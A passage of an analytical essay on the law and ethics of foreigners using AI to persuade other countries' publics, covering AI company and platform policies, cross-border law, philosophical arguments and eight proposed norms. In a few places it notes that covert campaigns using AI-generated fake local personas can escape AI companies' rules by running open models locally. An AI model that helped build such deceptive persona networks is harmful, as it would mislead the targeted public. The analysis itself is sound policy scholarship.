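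The target country's own law may be the strictest, as in Russia. Since 2022 Russia has been able to label anybody it considers "under foreign influence" a foreign agent, even if they receive no foreign money. It can also declare a foreign organisation "undesirable", after which Russians who take part in its activities or donate to it risk prosecution. A charity that puts its name on everything it publishes makes these laws easy to apply, and its readers bear most of the risk.

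### What the companies forbid

AI companies and social networks can close a private person's account without proving anything in court. Anthropic says it has disrupted misuse by "politically motivated individuals," among others, and it sometimes passes information to the authorities.

Anthropic's usage policy used to forbid nearly all campaign material. The version in force since September 2025 is looser, but it still forbids covert influence operations and political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Customers who offer a chatbot to the public must disclose that it is an AI. An honest letter against a war seems to comply with these rules, but a campaign that sorted Russians by their likely views and wrote to each group differently might not.

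OpenAI's policy is harder on honest campaigners. The version published in October 2025 forbids deception and impersonation, but also "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference". The ban on campaigning applies even to people who are open about it. A foreigner who asked ChatGPT to help write signed letters urging Ohioans to vote for a candidate would probably break this rule. The rule is less clear for a letter about a war when no election is coming up, because "campaigning" can mean working for a candidate or promoting any cause.

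The large platforms mostly regulate identity and money:

- **Fake accounts.** Meta, YouTube, TikTok and X all forbid networks of accounts that mislead people about who runs them. This covers the fake locals, whatever their politics and whoever is paying.
- **Advertising.** Meta requires people who buy political advertisements to prove their identity and be located in the country they want to reach. TikTok bans paid political advertising outright. An honest foreigner is therefore shut out, while a dishonest one can try to borrow a local identity.
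- **Bulk messages.** Platforms limit identical or unsolicited messages as spam. A polite, signed letter sent to 10,000 strangers can break these rules as easily as an advert for fake watches.

Ordinary posts are the main way an honest foreigner can try to persuade people in another country. Anyone may use their own account to tell Russians or Americans what they think of a war, in any language, and may use AI to translate. This is of limited use in Russia because the government has blocked Facebook, Instagram and X since March 2022.

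### The four test cases

| Case | Rules it probably breaks | Rules that probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The open letter-writer | EU data protection law, if she is careless with addresses; platform spam rules; perhaps OpenAI's ban on campaigning | Non-intervention, the 1936 convention, the AI Act's duties on users |
| The fake locals | Rules of AI companies and platforms | The same treaties; the UK offence, because the audience is Russian |
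| The labelled chatbot | None, if it avoids elections and handles data properly | Non-intervention; the UK offence, because it misrepresents nothing |
| The hired agency | Rules of AI companies and platforms; US registration law if it works inside the United States; the UK offence if it deceives Britons for a foreign state | Most laws, if it works from abroad for a private client |

The rules leave the biggest gap in the second case. The woman can pose as 500 invented Russians without clearly committing a crime in Portugal, as long as she doesn't defraud anyone or steal a real person's identity. If the law treats her as the system's developer, the AI Act might require her software to tell people it is a machine when it chats with them. Apart from that, she mainly risks losing her accounts, and she can avoid the AI companies' rules by running an open model on her own computer.

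Whether the same campaign is legal can depend on its audience. If her 500 characters were British and she meant them to help a foreign government, she could face up to 14 years in prison. If they were Americans who discussed only issues, American election law would probably not apply to her, but it would if she paid for advertisements telling Americans how to vote, even under her real name.

Hired agencies benefit most from working across borders. The French agency that Anthropic caught wrote about the United States, Brazil and Congo from France. American registration law applies to agents who act inside the United States, and the British offence requires a link to a foreign power, which nobody could establish because the agency's clients were unknown. EU transparency rules would cover its paid political advertising in Europe, but an article posing as ordinary news has no label to inspect.

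Laws are hard to enforce across borders even when they apply. Russia can convict the woman in Lisbon in her absence, and international law has long allowed a state to punish foreigners who threaten its security if they come within its reach. But countries normally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries. Portugal would have no reason to hand her over for writing letters, though she would be at risk if she travelled to a country that might.

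## Which norms should apply

The law would let the woman in Lisbon pose as 500 Russians but could punish her for mishandling a mailing list. Whether she should write to strangers in Russia at all, and how, is mostly a moral question. There are good arguments both for letting her and for restraining her.

### The argument for liberty

1. People may speak to foreigners and hear from them.
2. A private person is not a state and lacks the powers that make foreign interference dangerous.
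3. People whom a country's policy affects may argue about that policy.
4. So private people may try to persuade a foreign public, under the same moral rules that apply at home.

The claim about speech is the least controversial. Cibralic (2023), in *Influence, War, and Ethics*, observes that liberal democracies largely give foreigners the same privilege of trying to sway opinion that they give their own citizens. Listeners also have an interest, since a Russian who wants to know what people abroad think of the war is worse off if nobody abroad may write to her.

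But a right to speak doesn't include a right to other people's attention, and the Lisbon letters go to 10,000 people who didn't ask for them. That is a reason to send fewer letters and to stop when somebody objects. Domestic campaigners also send unsolicited letters, so it isn't a reason for foreigners in particular to keep quiet.

The distinction between private people and states matters because most philosophical writing on interference is about states that use force or threats. In *Climate Activism Across Borders*, Rafanelli extends the discussion to private groups and considers how much control foreigners have over the people they try to influence. In the 1980s, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank made loans to developing countries conditional on free-market reforms. Rafanelli calls this highly controlling, because a country in crisis could hardly refuse. An environmental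 group in New Delhi, by contrast, controlled nobody when it published a report in 1991 condemning calls for poor countries to cut their emissions. Rafanelli counts deception as control, because a deceiver decides for other people what they will conclude.

By this measure the woman's letter is fine and her fake locals are not, although the same private person is behind both. Treating all private people leniently is a problem because a few of them have more influence than many governments. Before Germany's 2025 election, Elon Musk, who owns X, publicly endorsed members of the far-right party AfD. Bayer (2025), in *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations*, uses cases like this to argue that private actors now hold a kind of power that once belonged only to states. Rafanelli would give the benefit of the doubt to people with little power in global politics, and how much power a speaker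 has seems a better test than whether the speaker is a government.

*Guardian* columnist Jonathan Freedland defended the paper's letters to Ohio by arguing that "U.S. policy now affects every citizen on the planet" and that everyone should therefore have a say in who becomes president, according to Poynter's *Guardian's 'My Fellow Non-Americans …' Backfires*.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin (2007) works out in full the idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a vote on it. A democracy can't decide by vote who its voters are, because it needs voters first. Countries usually let territory and shared history decide, on the assumption that neighbours affect one another's interests. But a government's fishing quota, which binds only its own fishermen, affects foreign fishermen too. A country can't simply include the people whom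 a decision actually affects, since it doesn't know who they are until it has decided. It would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

Goodin accepts that this can't be done, and suggests that international law could compensate outsiders instead. Many people would take the conclusion as proof that the principle is flawed. Fung and Gray recount in *The All-Affected Principle* that the political scientist Robert Dahl saw the same problem when a Latin American friend told him, half seriously, that his people should take part in American elections.

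The woman in Lisbon needs a much weaker claim, because she isn't asking for a vote in Russia. Fung and Gray point out that people can also have influence by speaking at a public meeting, joining a march or writing an opinion piece. Someone who thinks foreigners should never vote can still accept that they may argue about a war that affects them. Freedland's premise supports the *Guardian*'s readers in telling Americans how their government's policies affect other people, but it gives weaker support for letting those readers have a say in who wins the election.

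In *Politics and Foreign Donations*, Bengtson and Timmer (2026) find nothing about being foreign that makes political influence worse. Their example is Steven Schuurman, a Dutch entrepreneur who gave €1.25 million to Germany's Green Party in 2021 because of climate change, and a similar sum to two Dutch parties. They consider the objections that a foreign donor has no stake in the result, isn't subject to the country's laws, treats its citizens like children, or is meddling in other people's business. They argue that each objection also applies to some domestic donors or fails to apply to some foreign ones. For example, a Copenhagen resident who donates to a party in a local election in Aarhus can't vote there either. Bengtson and Timmer conclude that if large foreign donations are wrong, large domestic ones are wrong for the same reasons.

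They allow that foreigners may know less about a country and be harder to hold to account, but they set this aside as a difference of degree. That is fair, since they were looking for a special kind of wrong, but it doesn't settle which norms to adopt, because most rules depend on differences of degree. The woman in Lisbon can't read Russian and has no Russian friends to tell her when she has said something stupid, so a norm can reasonably require more care from her than from a campaigner in Moscow.

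### The argument for restraint

1. A people should settle its own affairs.
2. Outsiders undermine this when they deceive people or drown out local voices.
3. Outsiders don't bear the consequences of what they recommend.
4. So outsiders should hold back, even where locals may speak freely.

One American told *Guardian* readers who wanted to save the world to "begin with your own worthless corner of it", according to The Vindicator's *Americans express outrage in response to British letters*.

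The classic defence of letting a people settle its own affairs is Mill's *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859). Mill argues that people who have not won their own freedom won't keep it, because the struggle teaches them to value and defend it. He concludes that a free country should seldom help another people against its native rulers "otherwise than by the moral support of its opinion". The Lisbon letter falls within that exception. Mill was mainly worried about armies, which can win a revolution on a people's behalf, whereas a letter leaves the people to win it themselves.

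Mill also thought that peoples he called barbarians had almost no rights as nations, so the rule did not protect them. People who write to foreigners to correct their politics can slip into a milder version of the same attitude. Wu argues in *Challenging Paternalistic Interference* that even well-meant, non-forcible interference can wrong a country, because it often disguises self-interest as high principle, reflects arrogance and takes away the community's autonomy. This warning applies to the *Guardian*'s model letters. But a signed letter does not seem to take away anyone's autonomy, since the reader can ignore it.

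In *The Promise of Self-Determination*, Ohlin (2020) thinks lawyers should judge election interference by a people's right to determine its own future rather than by the usual rules on sovereignty. In *Election Interference*, Ohlin argues that outsiders are free to express their opinions but break the rules of membership when they pose as insiders.

Beitz's *Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem* (1989) describes the American government's covert operations as often manipulative and sometimes anonymous. It cites Goodin's definition of manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning what they would presumably want. AI personas posing as Russian locals meet both conditions, because they deceive people and few Russians would be happy to learn that their outspoken neighbours were software. Beitz mainly asks whether any form of accountability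 could control a government that acts in secret, and a private operator doesn't answer to a legislature at all.

MacIntosh objects in *Protecting Democracy by Commingling Polities* that hiding an author's identity can help people think for themselves. Suppose Vladimir Putin had an excellent argument for a project that would benefit both Russia and the United States. Americans would dismiss it if he signed it, so they would judge it more fairly without his name.

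This is a decent defence of leaving a name off, but it doesn't justify inventing locals. Five hundred invented Russians give readers false evidence that many Russians agree, which has nothing to do with how good the argument is. The prejudice may also be weaker than MacIntosh assumes, since a Chinese label made no detectable difference to how well a chatbot persuaded Americans.

The claim that foreign speakers don't bear the consequences of their advice is strongest when they call for action. Mill thought that the only real test of whether a people was ready for free government was its willingness to "brave labour and danger", and a foreigner who calls from abroad for a strike in Russia faces neither. Many domestic speakers also avoid the consequences of their advice, such as politicians too old to fight in the wars they support, but they still live under the resulting government, and their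 fellow citizens can sometimes punish them. The claim is weaker against someone who only asks people to consider an argument, except where the police punish readers for repeating it.

### Does a good cause excuse deception?

Russia is fighting a war of aggression, and some people will think that stopping it matters more than being honest with Russians. Fabre (2018), in *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion*, defends something close to this, though only for states. The argument runs as follows:

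1. People have democratic rights only so far as they use them in ways that respect human rights, including those of foreigners.
2. Voters forfeit those rights when they use them to enable mass violations of human rights.
3. So a state that thwarts their votes in order to prevent the violations does not wrong them.

Fabre imagines a president called Jones who has invaded a neighbour's eastern province and is running for re-election. The neighbour may aim propaganda at Jones's voters and pay for his opponent's campaign. It may even have a justification for tampering with the vote, much as someone may use force against an attacker.

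One objection is that voters may not know what they are enabling. In 1964, for example, many Americans voted for Lyndon Johnson because he said he wanted no wider war in Vietnam, while his administration was preparing for one. Fabre replies that if such voters would have opposed the war had they known, they should welcome the interference, and if they would have voted for Johnson anyway, they have forfeited their rights. But someone who would welcome the result might still object to foreigners choosing it for them.

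Fabre claims only that such interference is sometimes justified in principle. It has to be proportionate, and hacking and disinformation could cause so much distrust that they undermine democracy.

Even someone who accepts all this would struggle to apply it to the 500 fake Russians. If investigators expose them, the people who suffer most are the real Russian opponents of the war, who have done nothing to forfeit their rights. Fabre does allow a state to infringe innocent people's rights to save others from grave harm, as even just wars do. But the harm to innocent people has to achieve something, and most covert AI campaigns on record reached few real people. A private operator also has nobody to check her judgement that her cause is good enough. The people who ran fake accounts for the other side, if they cared about their cause, were probably just as sure of it.

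### If everybody did it

Mill insisted that a rule against intervention had to bind despots as well as free states, because otherwise it would only stop the better side from helping. Permissions should likewise apply to both. Michael Blake's reply to Rafanelli, *Modesty, toleration, and persuasion*, asks whether principled illiberal regimes would have the same right to try to reform liberal democracies.

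If the woman in Lisbon may send open letters to 10,000 Russians, a Russian should be allowed to send open letters to 10,000 Portuguese arguing that their country should stop helping Ukraine. She might dislike his letters, but she would have little reason to object to them. She probably would object if he invented 500 Portuguese people who agreed with him, which is a good reason for her not to invent 500 Russians.

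Sheer numbers can make even honest messages intolerable. Suppose 100,000 people each use AI to send 10,000 messages a day to a country with 50 million adults:

100,000 × 10,000 / 50,000,000 = 20

Every adult would get 20 messages a day from strangers abroad. If the senders' country were the same size, only one adult in 500 would have to take part. At a minute per message, the audience would spend nearly 17 million hours a day reading, while the senders would spend almost no time.

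| Senders | Messages from each | What each adult gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000, once | 0.0002 (one adult in 5,000 gets a message) |
| 100,000 | 10,000, once | 20 in total |
| 100,000 | 10,000 a day | 20 a day |
| 100,000 | 71 a day | 1 a week |
| 1,000,000 | 7 a day | 1 a week |

Most of the damage comes from sending every day. If 100,000 people each sent one batch of 10,000 letters a year, every adult would get one letter every two and a half weeks, which most people could put up with. But no sender knows how many others are writing, so nobody can work out a fair share.

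Filters would block most of the flood of messages. This would help the audience but not honest senders, because a filter that can't distinguish sincere strangers from fake ones will probably block both.

### Eight proposed norms

Some of the norms that might apply would burden people who have to hide, mainly dissidents inside a country and exiles whose relatives still live there.

Requiring speakers to say who and where they are would help a government avoid blaming the wrong state. They should also have to say who is paying them, because Radio Free Europe gave its name and address but hid its CIA funding. But a Russian in Berlin who signs a letter against the war may put her parents in Kazan at risk. MacIntosh warns that rules on authorship could harm people who need anonymity to resist tyranny, and would be hard to enforce. A better norm is to say nothing false about yourself and to admit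 what you are leaving out. "A Russian living abroad who can't safely give her name" gives readers most of what they need to know, and a newspaper that knows her could vouch for her. Platforms can enforce part of this norm with location labels, but anyone with a VPN can get around them.

Exiles risk almost nothing by disclosing their use of AI, since a notice that software wrote or translated a message doesn't reveal who sent it. The notice keeps readers from thinking that a stranger spent time writing to them, and it warns them about translation errors. Experiments suggest that it doesn't make messages much less persuasive, though it may put some people off replying. AI companies can make their own chatbots disclose that they are AI, but they can't control a model running on somebody's home computer.

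The ban on fake locals has the most support because it fits both arguments. Liberty protects people who want to speak, and the 500 Russians don't exist. The UN Human Rights Committee says voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind", which Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, quotes in a discussion of foreign disinformation. A dissident in Moscow who posts under a false name is still a local. An exile in Berlin who claims to still live in Moscow is a harder case, since readers may listen more to someone who seems to share their risks, but she can leave out her location instead of inventing one.

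Platforms and AI companies already forbid people from posing as locals, but they catch only some of those who do, and late enforcement can hurt the audience. In Romania's 2024 presidential election, new TikTok accounts promoted a little-known candidate with AI-generated posts in synchronised waves. Bayer reports that the constitutional court annulled the election, although it remained unclear who was behind the accounts. The annulment discarded the votes people had cast, apparently without any penalty for whoever ran the accounts.

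A norm against incitement and promises of help is meant to prevent a repeat of 1956, when some of Radio Free Europe's programmes encouraged Hungarians to expect help that never came. A foreigner shouldn't urge people to take risks she doesn't share. This restricts exiles most, because an opposition leader abroad may have followers at home who want to know when to strike. The norm should let exiles pass on what organisers inside the country have decided, along with an honest account of the danger. The woman in Lisbon can tell her chatbot never to say that a protest is safe, and have a Russian speaker test it with a few hundred awkward questions before releasing it to the public. That would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Her government could prosecute clear incitement to violence but would rarely learn what a chatbot had said in private.

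Protecting recipients means keeping no record of who agrees, deleting conversations, and leaving out donation links and requests to forward the message. Dissidents gain the most from this. The sender loses some readers and much of her evidence about whether the letters work. European data protection authorities could enforce parts of this norm against someone in Lisbon, but a sender in a country without such laws would be bound only by conscience. A sender's promise to delete conversations covers only her own copies, and the AI company may keep others. Running an open model on her own computer would avoid that problem, though open models also help people posing as locals escape the rules.

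A limit on message volume is easy to support in principle but hard to set. Signed messages need a limit too. MacIntosh notes that hundreds of signed advertisements for a rich candidate can beat a few dozen for a poor one by repetition alone. The simplest rule is one unrequested message per person unless the person replies. That stops a single campaign from pestering people, but it doesn't stop 100,000 campaigns from sending one message each. A cap on total messages would hurt exiles who write to censored countries, because they may need to send 100 messages to get one through. Phone companies and platforms could enforce either rule, but censors would welcome it as an excuse to block messages.

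Staying out of election periods would avoid the situation where the evidence of backlash is strongest. Bayer notes that, in the three months before an election, French law already lets the broadcasting regulator suspend a foreign-controlled channel that deliberately spreads false information likely to affect the vote.

But a ban on all foreign persuasion would silence people abroad just before a vote that affects them. MacIntosh thinks foreigners cheat because they have a stake in the result and no recognised voice. He suggests giving them one, for example by requiring American media to carry some foreign journalism. Exiles who can still vote at home would lose a great deal from a ban, and a dictator could use a sham election to keep his critics abroad quiet.

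A better norm would ask foreigners not to tell people whom to vote for, but let them argue about issues. The experiment in Lebanon supports this, since only taking sides divided people. Hardly anyone could enforce even this narrower norm against a foreigner acting alone. Bayer finds that election laws mostly bind domestic parties and donors.

Publishing what was sent would expose campaigns that tell different groups opposite things, as the French advertising agency did. It would also let Russians read the whole letter when the evening news quotes only its worst line. A campaign should publish its own messages and its instructions to the chatbot, but not the replies, because publishing those would be dangerous. Censors could use the texts to build filters, so a few weeks' delay seems sensible. Exiles could publish under a pseudonym or through a newspaper. No authority could check that the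 published texts were complete, but a recipient who had kept a letter missing from them could show that they weren't.

Governments whose populations are targeted also need a norm for how they describe these campaigns. A ministry that calls 10,000 letters an attack makes escalation harder to avoid. Cibralic argues against calling influence campaigns "information warfare" outside an armed conflict, partly because the term makes a military response seem permissible when nobody has caused any physical damage.

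### Verdicts on the four cases

The open-letter writer may send her letters. Pasquali, in a response to Rafanelli, thinks foreign influence that lacks the contentious features of real interventions needs little justification. That is too relaxed for Russia, where people can go to prison for repeating what the letter says. The letter-writer should have a Russian speaker check the text, send it once, and leave out anything that asks readers to pass it on. Someone who cares more about self-government might ask her to put the letter on a website and wait for Russians to find it. That would be more polite, but hardly anyone would read it because the Russian government blocks so much of the internet.

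She shouldn't run the fake locals, even against an unjust war. People who accept Fabre's argument may disagree if the stakes are high enough and the deception would work. They would need much better evidence that it works than anyone has now, and they would have to justify making real dissidents easier to dismiss.

The charity may run its labelled chatbot. The chatbot's main faults are that it makes false claims and, less obviously, that it can't be persuaded. Blake asks whether persuasion is respectful when nothing could change the persuader's mind. A chatbot instructed to argue one side is designed this way, so no reply from a Russian, however good, will change its position. The charity could give users a way to reach a person who can change the charity's view. Unlike a leaflet, which nobody expects to persuade, a chatbot seems to listen, so this is worth doing even if some people think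 it unnecessary.

The hired agency is in the wrong as long as it hides its client. If it named the client and posted under its own name, it would be an ordinary public relations firm, and the norms for the letter-writer would apply to it. Its employees can refuse to work on an account if nobody will tell them who is paying.

Musk's support for the AfD is harder to judge than any of these cases. His endorsement was public and under his own name, so it breaks only the norm against telling foreigners whom to vote for. People who think it was much worse than a letter from Lisbon are probably objecting to his power over what X's users see, which norms for people with mailing lists don't address. Bengtson and Timmer's reasoning suggests limiting what the very rich can do in politics, both at home and abroad. Others would see such limits as a bigger threat to free speech than anything Musk said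 about Germany.

People will also disagree about volume. Each of the 100,000 senders does almost no harm with her own messages, and if she stopped, each adult would receive one fewer message every 14 years. Some philosophers would say she has therefore done nothing wrong, while others would say she shouldn't do what she couldn't accept from everyone else. The second view seems right for someone who sends 10,000 messages every day, but much less obviously right for someone who does it once.
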